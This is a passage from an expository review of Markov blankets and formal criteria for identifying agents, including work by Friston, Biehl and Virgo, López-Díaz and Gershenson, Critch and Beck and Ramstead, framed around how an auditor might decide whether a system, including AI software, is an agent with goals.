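Another commentator argued that belonging to a model is no objection to blankets, because models are all we ever have. On this view, Pearl and Friston blankets could differ only in whether we apply them to hidden variables or observations. But some conclusions depend on the modeller's choices much more than others. Physiologists can describe a knee in very different degrees of detail and still agree that the hammer is not part of the patient, whereas adding one variable to the model changes the blanket of the cortical command.

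A more promising defence is to accept that there are many boundaries. On this view, we should not expect a general theory of agents to supply a single one, and the extra assumptions that pick out a boundary are neither arbitrary nor a sign of instrumentalism. A test for agents could work if it had a rule for choosing among the boundaries, and the extra assumptions might provide that rule. But the spinal neurons have a blanket too, so defenders of the test would still have to explain how the assumptions exclude them.

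In *Maps and territories, smoke, and mirrors*, Friston (2022) considered whether the two blankets are different things, whether researchers use blankets to make claims about what exists, and whether any one blanket is privileged. On the last question, he and other co-authors had written in 2021 that "there is no pretense that there is any unique particular partition", and that starting from different internal states would give a different one.

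In *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) accept the warning but reject the sharp division. A modeller can begin with a blanket as a tool and then add features of the actual boundary, such as the processes by which a cell makes its own membrane. With these additions, the model becomes more specific about how the system works and so moves towards realism by degrees. Bruineberg and colleagues had worried that the blanket itself would then contribute nothing. Seth and colleagues reply that it still helps to specify the parts of the model that concern boundaries.

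They also distinguish being a model from having one. An outside observer can treat a Watt governor as a model of its surroundings, but the governor doesn't use a model. A brain that predicts its own sensory input with an internal model is better described as having one. According to Seth and colleagues, we are justified in supposing that a system has a model if doing so leads to new, testable predictions. An auditor could apply that standard to a computer program without first deciding whether blankets are real.

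Williams, in *Markov blankets*, treats the disagreement as one case of the long dispute between realists and instrumentalists about scientific models. She agrees that a realist cannot determine the boundary from the mathematics alone, and says the realist still needs an account of implementation, meaning how the variables in the model correspond to parts of the physical system. Such an account might require the model and the system to resemble each other in specified respects, or it might map elements of the model onto groups of neurons, perhaps untidily. With either account, we would know what it takes for a blanket to be physically present, but not which of the blankets present belongs to an agent.

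Two commentaries move the blanket into the agent's own view of the world. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) argues that the loose definition of Friston blankets hides the difference between observing and intervening. Someone who watches many knees will learn that hammer taps and kicks go together. But to learn what its own actions do, a creature has to act and see what changes, which requires a representation of its own boundary. The paper therefore locates the blanket "in the eye of the beholder".

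Yon and Corlett (2022), in *Causal surgery under a Markov blanket*, turn a similar idea into a psychological hypothesis. People and other animals may build a "cognitive blanket", a set of beliefs about what they can and cannot control, and refine it by experimenting. If so, they should explore more when they are unsure what their actions bring about, whereas exploration caused only by noise in the brain would not follow their uncertainty in this way. So far the evidence in humans is tentative. An advantage of the hypothesis is that experiments can test whether a system represents its own boundary, since that depends on how the system works, even if the scientist's blanket is only a tool. Testing for this would miss some agents, though, because a simple animal may get by on learned associations and never represent its boundary.

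*The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) argues that the original paper was too lenient and that, even if we accept Friston blankets as a theoretical construct, they don't do what supporters of the free energy principle want them to do.

In *The Emperor Is Naked*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) organised their response to the commentaries around three questions: whether Friston blankets are just Pearl blankets, what using them commits people to believing about the world, and what they can explain. Their original paper had concentrated on blankets, but they closed the response by criticising the indiscriminate use of both Markov blankets and the free energy principle. One commentator had asked whether the original paper's title, which alludes to swindlers who sell an emperor invisible clothes, was an accusation of deceit. Bruineberg and colleagues answered that they were criticising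 proposals and the use of concepts, not the people who put them forward.

### Finding agents under each reading

On the instrumental reading, calling a system an agent means choosing a certain kind of model for it. The modeller draws a boundary, labels some variables as senses and others as actions, and assigns the system a preferred outcome. The modeller can still choose badly, because the model may make poor predictions or a simpler one may predict just as well.

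The controller in the control box from earlier is usually on when the sensor reads hot and usually off when it reads cold. We could say that it is trying to keep the reading cold, or we could write a two-entry table giving the probability that it is on for each reading. The table predicts the controller's behaviour as well as the goal does and requires fewer assumptions, so we have no reason to bring in a goal. But if someone rewired the cooler to blow hot air, and after a while the controller started switching off when the reading was hot, the old table would fail, whereas the goal would have led us to expect the change. It would then be useful to call the controller an agent.

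This reading has consequences that an auditor may find uncomfortable. Two auditors with different logs or purposes can reach different verdicts on the same system without either making a mistake. A system can also stop counting as an agent because somebody has found a simpler description of it, even though the system itself has not changed.

On the realist reading, whether a system is an agent is a fact about the system and doesn't depend on what anyone records, so if two auditors disagree, at least one of them is wrong. This is probably closer to what people have in mind when they ask whether an AI system has goals of its own. But the realist needs premises that establish which variables are the real parts of the system, which of them to start from, and why a statistical boundary should coincide with a physical one. Conditional independence cannot supply such premises, and Bruineberg and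 colleagues found that nobody had yet given an independent argument for them.

Williams's question about implementation is often easier to answer for software, because an engineer can look up where a program stores each variable. But the engineer can't look up which variables to start from. In the knee example, we could tell that the blanket was wrong because we already knew which parts belonged to the patient. When a program calls other programs, runs on several machines and shares files with its users, nobody knows in advance which parts belong to it, so an auditor might not notice if its blanket contained the equivalent of the doctor's hammer.

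## Rocks, thermostats and cells, and what separates agents from other things

An auditor who has drawn a boundary in the right place must still ask whether the thing inside it is an agent, because many things with good boundaries are not agents. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026), which applies the free energy principle to product design, gives a cup a Markov blanket made up of its wall, rim and handle, on the grounds that all influence between inside and outside has to pass through them.

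A rock has a blanket too. Treat the surroundings as external, the rock's outermost layer as sensory, the layer beneath it as active and the core as internal. Each part exchanges heat and pressure only with its neighbours, so the core and the surroundings never affect each other directly, and the rock satisfies the rule about what may influence what. If it is also in thermal equilibrium with its surroundings, the blanket holds exactly at every instant. The probability of any arrangement then depends on its energy, which is a sum of terms for neighbouring parts:

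p(η, s, a, μ) ∝ exp{−[E₁(η, s) + E₂(s, a) + E₃(a, μ)]/kT}

Here T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. For fixed s and a, the expression splits into one factor containing only η and another containing only μ, so the surroundings and the core are independent. The rock fits the definition better than a living cell does, because a cell is not in equilibrium and researchers still dispute whether such systems have blankets at an instant.

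The definition also treats the two sides of a blanket alike. Swapping the labels "internal" and "external", and "sensory" and "active", leaves the rule about what may influence what unchanged. In the control box, the swap makes the air the agent, which senses the cooler and acts on the thermometer. If the box infers the temperature of the air, the air also infers the state of the controller. If whatever a system usually does counts as what it prefers, both have goals as well. Pearson mentions a similar criticism, called the "Markov blanket trick", that anyone who imposes a partition after the fact can redescribe any dynamics as inference, which makes the claim hard to falsify.

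To exclude rocks and rooms, researchers have added conditions on how a system moves, on whether we can consistently assign it beliefs and a goal, and on whether it makes and repairs itself.

### Strange particles

Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, look for the extra condition in physics. They work with whole trajectories, so they can use a blanket over histories and do without a steady state. They call a set of internal states together with its blanket a particle, and sort particles in three ways:

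- An active particle has active states, and an inert one has none. Nothing inside an inert particle can affect the outside, so nobody could ever find out whether it infers anything. Their example is the interior of a black hole.
- A dissipative particle is subject to random noise. A conservative particle is an active one in which the noise is negligible, as it may be in any large object, because the random motions of its parts average out.
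- In an ordinary particle, the active states directly influence the internal states. In a strange particle they do not, so the internal states register the particle's own actions only through its senses. A strange particle must also be conservative.

Friston and colleagues restrict any claims about minds to active particles, which they think avoids the view that everything has a mind. But the rock is active in this sense, because its core warms the layer we labelled active. The rock is also large enough to be conservative.

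Apparent purpose enters with conservative particles. Without noise, the probability of each path of the internal and active states depends on a quantity called expected free energy:

expected free energy = expected cost − expected information gain

Paths with a lower expected free energy are more probable, and expected free energy rises with the surprisal of what the particle senses along the path. The particle therefore looks as if it plans like de Vries's robot footballers, seeking out preferred sensations while trying to learn what causes them. "Preferred" here only means typical of that particle.

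This result also breaks the symmetry between a thing and its surroundings. It holds only for noise-free motion, and the world around a conservative particle is usually noisy, so the surroundings don't look purposeful in the same way. The less noisy side is then the agent. Suppose a program plays a video game that involves no chance, and picks its moves with an internal random number generator. The game's states follow exactly from the moves, but the program's states don't follow from what it sees on the screen. By this standard, the game is a better candidate for the agent than the program is. The modeller also has some choice about where to assign the noise. Friston and colleagues note that it may be possible to turn a noisy particle into a conservative one by treating the noise in its senses as fast-moving external states.

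A control box whose sensor and controller make no random errors shows what strangeness adds. No wire runs from the cooler back to the controller, so the cooler affects the controller only by cooling the air, which changes the sensor's reading. This makes the box a strange particle. Any history of readings gives a probability that the air is hot and a probability that the cooler has been running. The readings also determine the controller's own history, so an observer can match that history with both probabilities. On this interpretation, the controller estimates what its own cooler is doing, as one more hidden cause of its readings.

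Friston and colleagues illustrate the idea with a fish. To an onlooker, the fish is searching for food. In their account, the fish believes it is moving through the water in a way that happens to bring food to its mouth, and its movements make this belief true. They also describe a simulated agent that writes by hand. It expects its finger to be drawn to one point after another, as if by an outside force, and its arm moves to fulfil the expectation.

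But this apparent inference comes largely from a definition. Friston and colleagues define the estimate "stipulatively" as the probability of the external and active paths given the sensory path. They conjecture that each sensory path has its own most likely internal path, which can stand for that estimate. Neither the definition nor the conjecture shows that anything in the controller computes the state of the cooler.

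The strangeness condition does exclude the rock, because neighbouring parts of a rock influence each other in both directions. If the core touches an active layer, that layer acts directly on the core, which strangeness forbids. If the core touches a sensory layer, the core acts directly on that layer, which the original partition forbids. The same argument excludes anything with fully symmetric coupling, which is the only arrangement that reliably gives a blanket at an instant. Strange particles therefore generally need blankets defined over histories.

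The thermostat, however, qualifies. Friston and colleagues accept that a thermostat can show a weak sort of "sentient" behaviour, meaning behaviour that rests on inference. Yet if an engineer adds a wire that signals to the controller whether the cooler is running, the thermostat becomes an ordinary particle, even though its controller now has more information.

The cell is harder to classify. The filaments that move it also press on its interior, which would make it an ordinary particle. But Friston and colleagues say that a strange particle can contain further partitions, and that only some of its internal states need be out of reach of its actions. A modeller could therefore select such states in a cell and classify it as strange. Every category in this scheme depends on which states are labelled internal, sensory and active, so an auditor who labels them differently can get a different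 result.

### Looking ahead

Agency might instead be a matter of degree. Friston and colleagues are "deliberately vague" about how far into the future expected free energy extends. A particle with a short horizon responds to disturbances almost by reflex, as a bacterium does when it swims towards food. One with a long horizon may explore or prepare for changes. On this scale, a thermostat scores close to zero, a cell a little higher and a person much higher.

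A stricter standard in active inference reserves the word "intentional" for systems that choose their steps towards an intended end state. The two standards can give opposite results. In one simulation that Friston and colleagues describe, an agent sees a small part of a picture at a time and has to work out whether the face in it is upright, inverted or rotated. It makes eight eye movements, each to the spot it expects to be most informative. The modellers had suppressed its preferences, so it predicts the results of looking somewhere without preferring any particular result. A thermostat, by contrast, has a set temperature but cannot look ahead to it.

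A system's behaviour doesn't always reveal its horizon. A chess program can play an endgame perfectly from a stored table of positions, as if it were looking dozens of moves ahead, while hardly looking ahead at all. An auditor can use a blanket to identify which variables are the program's inputs and outputs, but to discover the horizon, the auditor would have to examine the program's internal workings or test it on positions the table doesn't cover.

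### Beliefs and goals as an interpretation

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, ask when we can consistently describe a system as having beliefs and a goal, without adding any physics. They start with a machine that has inputs, internal states and outputs, where the output depends only on the current internal state. Such a machine can represent the digital computers that control most artificial agents.

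They then consider a standard decision problem, the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The world has a hidden state that changes over time, partly in response to the solver's actions, and the solver receives only observations that depend on it. Every combination of hidden state and action has a reward, and the goal is to maximise the total expected reward, with later rewards counting for less.

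To interpret the machine as solving such a problem, an observer assigns to each internal state m a belief ψ(m), which is a probability distribution over the hidden states. The assignment has to meet two conditions:

1. Whenever an input moves the machine from m to m′, the belief ψ(m′) must be the one that Bayes' rule gives, starting from ψ(m) and taking account of the machine's action and the input.
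2. In every state m, the machine's output must be the best action for the belief ψ(m).

Biehl and Virgo define an agent as the system together with such an interpretation. Their worked example uses a problem that Edward Sondik solved in the 1970s. The machine's state is a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability that the hidden world is in condition 1 and not condition 2. At 0, the machine is certain of condition 2 and takes action 1, after which both conditions are equally likely. One of the two possible inputs has probability 0.2 in condition 1 and 0.6 in condition 2. If that input arrives, Bayes' rule gives condition 1 a probability of

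(0.5 × 0.2)/(0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.25

and the machine's own rule does move it from 0 to 0.25. The other input moves it to 2/3, which is also what Bayes' rule gives. The machine changes from action 1 to action 2 when its state reaches 0.1188, exactly where Sondik's optimal solution changes.

For Biehl and Virgo, the hidden world and its rewards don't have to exist outside the interpretation, and the machine never observes a reward. A system can be mistaken about the world and still be an agent, as long as its beliefs and actions are consistent. The free energy principle, by contrast, derives a system's model from the system's actual surroundings, so the model can't be wrong. Biehl and Virgo's view seems right for a program that learned in one environment and now runs in another.

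A thermostat that makes no random errors passes the test. Suppose it switches the cooler on after a hot reading and off after a cold one. We can assign the belief that the air is hot to the "on" state and the belief that it is cold to "off". In the decision problem, cold air earns a reward, and running the cooler cools the air but incurs a small penalty.

The original control box fails. Its controller makes random errors, so either reading can lead to either state. Bayes' rule allows only one belief after a given reading, so "on" and "off" must correspond to the same belief. The same action would then have to be best in both states, but the box acts differently in each. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) shows more generally that a machine with finitely many states can have a non-trivial interpretation only if some transitions between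 states are impossible, not just very improbable. An observer could avoid the box's failure by treating the controller's random draw as another input, but would then have to attribute to the box a belief that the draw carries information about the air.

Cells face the same difficulty because their chemistry is noisy. If any input could, however rarely, take a cell from any state to any other, we could not interpret the cell as acting differently in different states. Biehl and Virgo acknowledge that their definition requires exact Bayesian updating and leaves out approximate inference. But a rock easily meets the definition, because we can describe it as a machine that could move or stay, always stays, and faces a problem in which moving is penalized.

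### How far beliefs and goals are unique

These interpretations are far from unique. The error-free thermostat can also be interpreted as solving a problem in which it wants hot air but believes that its sensor is wired backwards and that its cooler is a heater. After a hot reading, it would conclude that the air is cold and switch on what it takes to be the heater. Both interpretations fit the same machine, but they assign it opposite goals. We prefer the usual one because we know how the sensor is wired, but that knowledge comes from outside the machine. Virgo and colleagues suggest that outside knowledge, such as what a designer intended or what evolution selected for, might settle which interpretation to adopt.

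In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) consider a system's behaviour without its internal states, and model a goal as an event that the system tries to bring about at least once. They show that every system has at least a trivial interpretation in terms of beliefs and a goal, and that any deterministic behaviour is the single best way to pursue some goal, given some beliefs. For example, the system can be interpreted as believing that any departure from its actual behaviour would permanently end its chance of success. No kind of behaviour therefore sets deterministic agents apart from other deterministic systems. The mathematical companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), notes that earlier algorithms for telling agents from non-agents rely on additional assumptions.

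The beliefs we infer also depend on what we take the goal to be. In an example from McGregor and colleagues, a system enters situation X if it succeeds on its first step, which has probability 0.9, and situation Y if it fails. To succeed after that, it must take action A in X and action B in Y, but it can't tell the two situations apart. If its goal is to succeed at least once, it should always choose B, because in X it has already succeeded. An observer who thought its goal was to succeed from its present position, regardless of the past, would wrongly conclude that it considered X unlikely.

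In classical decision theory, an agent's preferences determine its utilities up to fairly simple transformations, but the preferences must already be known. An observer who has only the behaviour must work out beliefs and goals together, and McGregor and colleagues find that very different kinds of combinations can fit. They say their framework still lacks a way to identify the better combinations, and they suspect the answer lies in the limits on a system's memory and other resources.

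Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove that whenever a system succeeds at a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs that it updates in response to its senses. The model the observer attributes to the system may be trivial, which is how they account for simple devices that regulate something without any apparent model. Friston and colleagues cite a theorem that for any behaviour and any preferences, some prior beliefs make the behaviour optimal. They conclude that nobody can determine whether this describes what happens inside a system, because its internal states are private. That reason doesn't apply to software, since an engineer can read a program's memory and check whether anything there changes as the supposed belief should.

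The blanket's role is therefore preparatory. Biehl and Virgo assume that the machine's boundary is already given, and mention work on blankets as one way to separate a candidate system from the rest of the world. For a program with a documented interface, the engineer already has a set of inputs and outputs and could begin with the interpretation.

### Making and repairing the boundary

Unlike a thermostat, a cell makes its own parts. *A Matter of Time* draws on the work of the philosopher Kathryn Nave, who has made this difference central to her criticism of the free energy principle. An organism constantly breaks down and rebuilds its own boundary. A molecule in a cell's membrane today may have been food last week and may be waste next week. Somebody has to decide which variables represent the membrane before a Markov blanket can describe it. The blanket doesn't explain why the membrane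 exists, how it outlasts its molecules or why its survival matters to the cell.

A modeller could handle the turnover of the membrane's molecules by recording its permeability instead of their positions, since that variable would stay the same as molecules were replaced. But this works only while the cell keeps producing a membrane. Pearson suggests that dividing chemical spots offer a simple system for studying blankets that repeatedly re-form, since each division replaces one boundary with two.

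In *A Matter of Time*, Amahury López-Díaz and Carlos Gershenson start from self-production and bring in blankets afterwards. They use "constraint" for a fairly lasting structure that channels a faster process, as an enzyme channels a chemical reaction. Each constraint eventually wears out. In a living cell, other processes rebuild it, and those processes depend on constraints that the cell also rebuilds. For example, the membrane keeps enzymes together, and some of those enzymes help to make the membrane. López-Díaz and Gershenson call this closure. A system that is closed in this sense still takes in matter and energy from outside.

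They distinguish four conditions:

- **Autonomy:** the system rebuilds the constraints it depends on.
- **Goal-directedness:** it tends towards conditions in which it can continue to exist.
- **Agency:** it adjusts its dealings with its surroundings in the light of possible futures, using an internal organisation that it maintains itself.
- **Open-endedness:** it can change which variables, sensors and actions are available to it.

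This excludes the rock, which has no processes for rebuilding itself. A flame has a stable form but doesn't make the constraints that sustain it. A thermostat corrects deviations from a target, but people built its sensor and chose the target. A cell that senses and responds can qualify. If we remove sensing and response from the model, what remains can be autonomous but isn't an agent. Reproduction isn't enough either. López-Díaz and Gershenson class synthetic polymer vesicles that grow and reproduce as organised chemistry without full agency.

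One proposed measure of these differences is a semantic closure index. An investigator lists the parts that connect signals to their effects and weights each by how much the system's survival depends on it. The index is the share of the total weight that belongs to parts that the system itself produces or maintains and whose failure disrupts its sensing or control. A thermostat scores 0 because its sensor and controller, though they matter to its control, were made in a factory. A cell that makes all its own receptors and signalling molecules scores 1. The index is undefined for a rock, which has no such parts.

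To test for anticipation, an investigator would measure how much a candidate internal variable improves predictions of the system's future viability, and how much disrupting that variable impairs the system's adaptive behaviour. Both measurements are necessary because a variable might predict the future without affecting what the system does, or affect what it does without carrying any information about the future. López-Díaz and Gershenson describe their programme as preliminary.

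The index still depends on where the investigator draws the boundary. If the boundary also encloses the factory and the repair crew, the thermostat's parts come from inside the system and the score rises. López-Díaz and Gershenson treat the boundary as a hypothesis. The investigator states the boundary in advance, interrupts a constraint to see whether the system restores it, tracks what comes from outside, and repeats the analysis with other plausible boundaries. In the knee-jerk example, a blanket alone gave no reason to prefer the patient to the spinal neurons, but self-production does, because the neurons cannot stay alive without the rest of the body.

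López-Díaz and Gershenson introduce blankets only after this analysis. They draw the system as a network in which each process affects others after its own characteristic delay, and find the blanket of any group of variables in the usual way. For a component process, they ask whether it receives disturbances through structures that actually measure something, affects the rest of the system through structures that actually control something, and helps to maintain the processes that maintain it. If all three are true, the blanket describes a real interface. The result is a collection of nested and partly overlapping blankets, with no single one around the whole organism. In this theory, blankets only describe how the parts depend on one another.

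The theory doesn't require an agent to be made of living matter. A synthetic system could qualify if it regenerated its own constraints and used them to anticipate what might happen. López-Díaz and Gershenson argue that present AI systems can acquire impressive skills without doing this. For an auditor, though, the theory may exclude too much. A guided torpedo is not an agent by this standard, because it doesn't build or repair its own steering and people chose its target. It would still be useful for the crew of the ship it is following to assume that it will turn when they do.

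## Agents that move, and algorithms that track a changing blanket

A torpedo that follows a ship also raises a problem about boundaries. A Markov blanket is usually defined as a fixed set of variables. If those variables describe places, the torpedo will move outside those places, and nobody can say in advance where it will go, because its path depends on how the ship turns.

### The grasshopper argument

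Sam Eisenstat argued that this makes blankets unsuitable as the boundaries of agents, and Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, published the argument in November 2023. The argument starts from a physical model with no agents in it, which has one variable for the contents of each small region of space at each moment. Arrows run from each variable to the variables for the same region and its neighbours a moment later.

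Suppose the model contains a grasshopper that may hop left or right, depending on what it senses. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* uses this example to show that no choice of variables picks out exactly the grasshopper. If the inside of the blanket includes both landing places, it includes some empty air whichever way the grasshopper hops, and if it includes neither, it loses the grasshopper. The problem gets worse with time. After ten hops, each one step left or right, the grasshopper could be in any of eleven places, and a set that is certain to contain it is mostly air.

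Whether a set is a blanket depends on the model's probabilities before anyone looks at the values, so waiting to see which way the grasshopper goes doesn't help. Once an observer knows every value, there is nothing left to learn, so every set is trivially a blanket.

The modeller could instead use a single variable for the grasshopper at each moment, wherever it is. This model would have a suitable blanket, but the modeller must have found the grasshopper before building the model.

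John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that this definition of a blanket was too narrow. A blanket can be a set of nodes that cuts a graph in two, but it can also be any random variable that makes the inside and the outside independent once its value is known, and that variable may be computed from the whole state of the world. For example, the temperature of the grasshopper's skin always describes the grasshopper, although we would have to read it from different regions after every hop.

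Wentworth thought part of Eisenstat's argument still held, because anyone who could pick out the right variable would presumably know where the agent was. Demski disagreed, since we can know that variables such as skin temperature and the light on the skin form a blanket without knowing where the skin is.

Demski withdrew the general claim but pointed out that the wider definition makes it harder to distinguish a blanket's inputs from its outputs. In a causal graph, the arrows show which parts of a blanket carry influence inwards and which carry it outwards, but a variable computed from the whole state has no arrows of its own. We could raise the temperature of the grasshopper's skin by bringing a lamp closer or by moving the grasshopper somewhere warmer, and these would have different effects on everything else, so it is unclear what it means to change only this input. Active inference needs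 the distinction because it divides the blanket into sensory and active states.

### Boundaries that leak

Demski had aimed the argument mainly at Andrew Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), which defines the boundary of a living system. Critch divides the state of the world into an environment E, an interior V, a passive boundary P and an active boundary A. Each is a function of the whole state, so it can follow something that moves. Critch doesn't require perfect separation either, and measures how far a boundary falls short of it with two quantities:

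infiltration = I(V′, A′; E | V, A, P)

exfiltration = I(P′, E′; V | P, A, E)

A prime marks the next moment. I(X; Y | Z) is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much an observer who already knows Z learns about X from Y. It is zero exactly when X and Y are independent given Z. Critch combines the values for successive moments, for instance by averaging them or taking the largest.

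Suppose the control box has a badly sealed casing. The air is equally likely to be hot or cold at each moment, whatever it was before, and the sensor is right nine times in ten. The controller follows the sensor, except that one time in ten a draught makes it follow the air instead. On its own, the air provides 0.56 bits of information about the controller's next state. Once the sensor's reading is known, the air adds only 0.03 bits, which is the infiltration. This measurement depends on the conditions during the recording. If the casing leaks only in storms and the recording contains no storm, the measured infiltration is zero.

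In a comment on the proposal, Scott Garrabrant doubted that a boundary divides neatly into an active and a passive part, because both sides may seem to control some of its features, and neither may seem to control others.

Other researchers also treat blankets as a matter of degree. *On Bayesian mechanics* describes a "blanket index" that is zero for a perfect blanket and grows as the conditions for one fail. *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization* (Possati, 2025) assigns every point in space a density from 0, where inside and outside are fully coupled, to 1, where they are fully separate. The density depends on the observer and the scale of observation.

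These measures avoid the objection that perfect blankets are rare, but someone still has to decide how much leakage to allow. Gunnar Zarncke's *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (2025) describes a program that searches for agents in unlabelled data, and reports tests on simulated controllers in a shared environment. The program groups variables that carry information about one another and tests whether each group has a blanket, within a chosen tolerance. If the test fails, it tries again with fewer groups.

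When the controllers interacted or shared resources, the program quickly joined them into a single agent. This would be a serious fault in an audit, since the auditor may need to know that two AI systems working together are separate. The program also grouped controllers that behaved identically into one agent. Zarncke compares them to separate solar panels that all respond to the sun in the same way. The program tended to misclassify variables that rarely changed, so Zarncke modified the simulated controllers to avoid rare changes.

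### Labels that change over time

*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, by Jeff Beck and Maxwell Ramstead, handles movement differently, by keeping the elements of the system the same and giving each a label that can change. One molecule can be part of a cell's surroundings, then its membrane, then its interior. This partly answers the objection about self-renewing organisms that Nave (2022) raised in *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on*.

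Beck and Ramstead accept that blankets are far too common to identify objects, and that allowing blankets to move adds vastly more of them. Requiring a blanket to stay in place excludes a flame travelling along a fuse, but still lets any stretch of the fuse qualify as an object. They therefore prefer the partition that gives the simplest description of the whole system, a criterion that the free energy principle doesn't provide.

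Their model summarises the environment, the boundary and the interior in three short lists of numbers, s, b and z. Written together as x, these change according to

x′ = Ax + c + noise, with A = [[A_ss, A_sb, 0], [A_bs, A_bb, A_bz], [0, A_zb, A_zz]]

The two zeros prevent the environment and the interior from affecting each other directly. The blanket is the whole history of b.

The observed elements might be particles, or points along a fuse. At each moment, an element's label says whether it belongs to the environment, the boundary or the interior, and so which of the three summaries drives its measurements. A label may stay the same or change to or from "boundary", but it can never jump between "interior" and "environment". With the labels in the order environment, boundary, interior, the probabilities of moving from one to another might be

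T = [[0.9, 0.1, 0], [0.05, 0.9, 0.05], [0, 0.1, 0.9]]

A food molecule entering a cell must therefore count as part of the boundary for at least one step. The quickest route in takes two steps and has probability 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005.

An algorithm can find the exact best labels only for tiny systems. Detecting blankets is NP-hard even when they stay still, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. If each of 200 points on a fuse can take one of three labels, there are about 10⁹⁵ possible labelings at a single moment, and the recording in one of Beck and Ramstead's demonstrations has 800 moments. The ban on jumps removes some combinations but leaves far too many to try one by one.

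Beck and Ramstead avoid the exact problem by assuming that a few hidden numbers can summarise the system, and then improving a guess in rounds (a method called variational Bayesian expectation maximisation). Each round has three steps:

1. Hold the current estimates of s, b and z fixed, and work out how probable each label is for each element at each moment, using the whole recording.
2. Hold those label probabilities fixed, and estimate the paths of s, b and z.
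3. Re-estimate the matrices and noise levels, keeping the zeros in place.

The rounds are meant to raise a score called the evidence lower bound, which is variational free energy with its sign reversed. The score rewards a good fit and penalises complexity, so hidden numbers that don't improve the fit tend to drop out. The procedure can settle on a solution that no small change improves, even though a better one exists, so Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times for each demonstration and kept the highest-scoring result.

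The free energy here is a property of the researcher's model. Beck and Ramstead say that labelling something as an object minimises the observer's surprise, whereas the usual claim is that things themselves minimise surprise. They add that a label is good if it helps with prediction and compression, and need not have any metaphysical significance. This puts the algorithm on the instrumental side of the dispute about blankets, although Beck and Ramstead also speak of carving the world at its joints.

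### The four demonstrations

The first demonstration is a simulated Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls in which a ball swinging in at one end knocks a ball out at the other. An earlier method that used fixed blankets found a single object centred on the middle ball, however many balls were swinging. The new algorithm most often labelled the moving balls as the object and the resting balls as the environment, and it labelled balls as boundary only briefly, during a collision. Its second most common solution made the resting balls the boundary between the moving balls on one side, labelled as the object, and those on the other, labelled as the environment. Beck and Ramstead regard both solutions as natural ways to see the cradle, but an auditor needs a single boundary for each system.

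The second example is a flame moving along a fuse. The algorithm received the temperature, fuel and oxidiser at 200 points in 200 simulated burns. In the highest-scoring solutions, it labelled the flame as the object and the front and back of the burning zone as its boundary. When one flame went out partway through the recording, the object disappeared. Some lower-scoring runs labelled the burned fuse as the object instead. The internal variable z mostly tracked the release of heat, while the environment's variable s tracked the flame's position. Under the free energy principle, internal states should encode the outside, but here the environment's variable encoded the object's position better than the internal variable did.

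The third system has only one element, a point moving chaotically in three dimensions on the Lorenz attractor, which has two lobes. The algorithm labelled the point "object" near one lobe, "environment" near the other and "boundary" on the way between them. Beck and Ramstead suggest reading this as a single thing that changes phase. So a label can mark a period in a thing's history. In a recording of a computer program, the algorithm might label the program "object" when it is busy and "environment" when it is idle.

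The last demonstration uses Particle Lenia, an artificial-life simulation in which scattered particles gather into something like a cell with a nucleus and a membrane. Beck and Ramstead allowed for eleven objects, and the algorithm used five: a disordered state, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a loose nucleus and a tight nucleus. Eight particles between the nucleus and the membrane kept changing labels. The two membranes are stages of one structure, as are the two nuclei. None of the five objects is the whole cell, so if the cell is the nearest thing to an agent in the simulation, the algorithm did not identify the agent as an object.

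Beck and Ramstead judge these results by how well they agree with human intuition. That is reasonable for flames and swinging balls, but nobody has reliable intuitions about the boundaries of unfamiliar software. They also warn against relying on the fitted models for prediction. The linear equations treat any nonlinear behaviour as noise, and without new data the labels soon drift towards fixed probabilities that don't depend on the particular element. An auditor therefore can't use the algorithm to predict what a system will do after something disturbs it.

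### Objects, types and agents

The algorithm finds objects and types of object. Beck and Ramstead count two objects as the same type in a strong sense if the histories of their boundaries have the same statistics, and in a weak sense if the boundaries have the same long-run statistics. A boundary's history includes everything that goes in and comes out, so its statistics determine the object's policy, meaning the probability of each action given what the object has sensed. They also determine how the surroundings respond, so a type is specific to an environment.

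The type does not depend on what happens inside, so a chess program that searches ahead belongs to the same type as one that plays identically from a stored table.

Beck and Ramstead do connect types with goals. Under the assumptions of one method for inferring rewards from behaviour, agents with the same long-run boundary statistics also have the same reward function. Zarncke similarly proposes to infer an agent's goals from its inputs and outputs, but hasn't yet built this into the program. Either approach would assign a reward to anything with a boundary, including a flame. Beck seems to accept this, since he argued in a January 2026 Machine Learning Street Talk interview, *VAEs Are Energy-Based Models?*, that mathematically there is no structural difference between an agent and a rock because both carry out policies that turn inputs into outputs.

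Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, prove a result that shows how little a division into agents can mean by itself. They define an agent as any device with a memory that turns inputs into outputs, possibly at random. Any pair of sequences x and y, they show, could have come from two such agents responding to each other. The reason is that we can always write the joint probability one step at a time:

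p(x, y) = p(x₀) × p(y₀ | x₀) × p(x₁ | x₀, y₀) × p(y₁ | x₀, y₀, x₁) × …

Two agents each remember everything so far, and one produces the next x while the other produces the next y. This description fits the daily temperatures of two cities as well as it fits a conversation.

Some divisions let an observer track a system with fewer numbers, though. If two agents have three memory states each, and one of them has three possible outputs, an observer who tracks them as a single system may need 26 numbers to represent what is known about their hidden states. Tracking the agents separately takes 10. Ehrlich and colleagues trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on sequences from such pairs. The networks learned to represent the two agents in separate parts of their internal activity. This supports Beck and Ramstead's decision to choose partitions by simplicity.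 But the advantage can disappear if the behaviour is recorded more coarsely, so the simplest division depends on how finely the system is measured.

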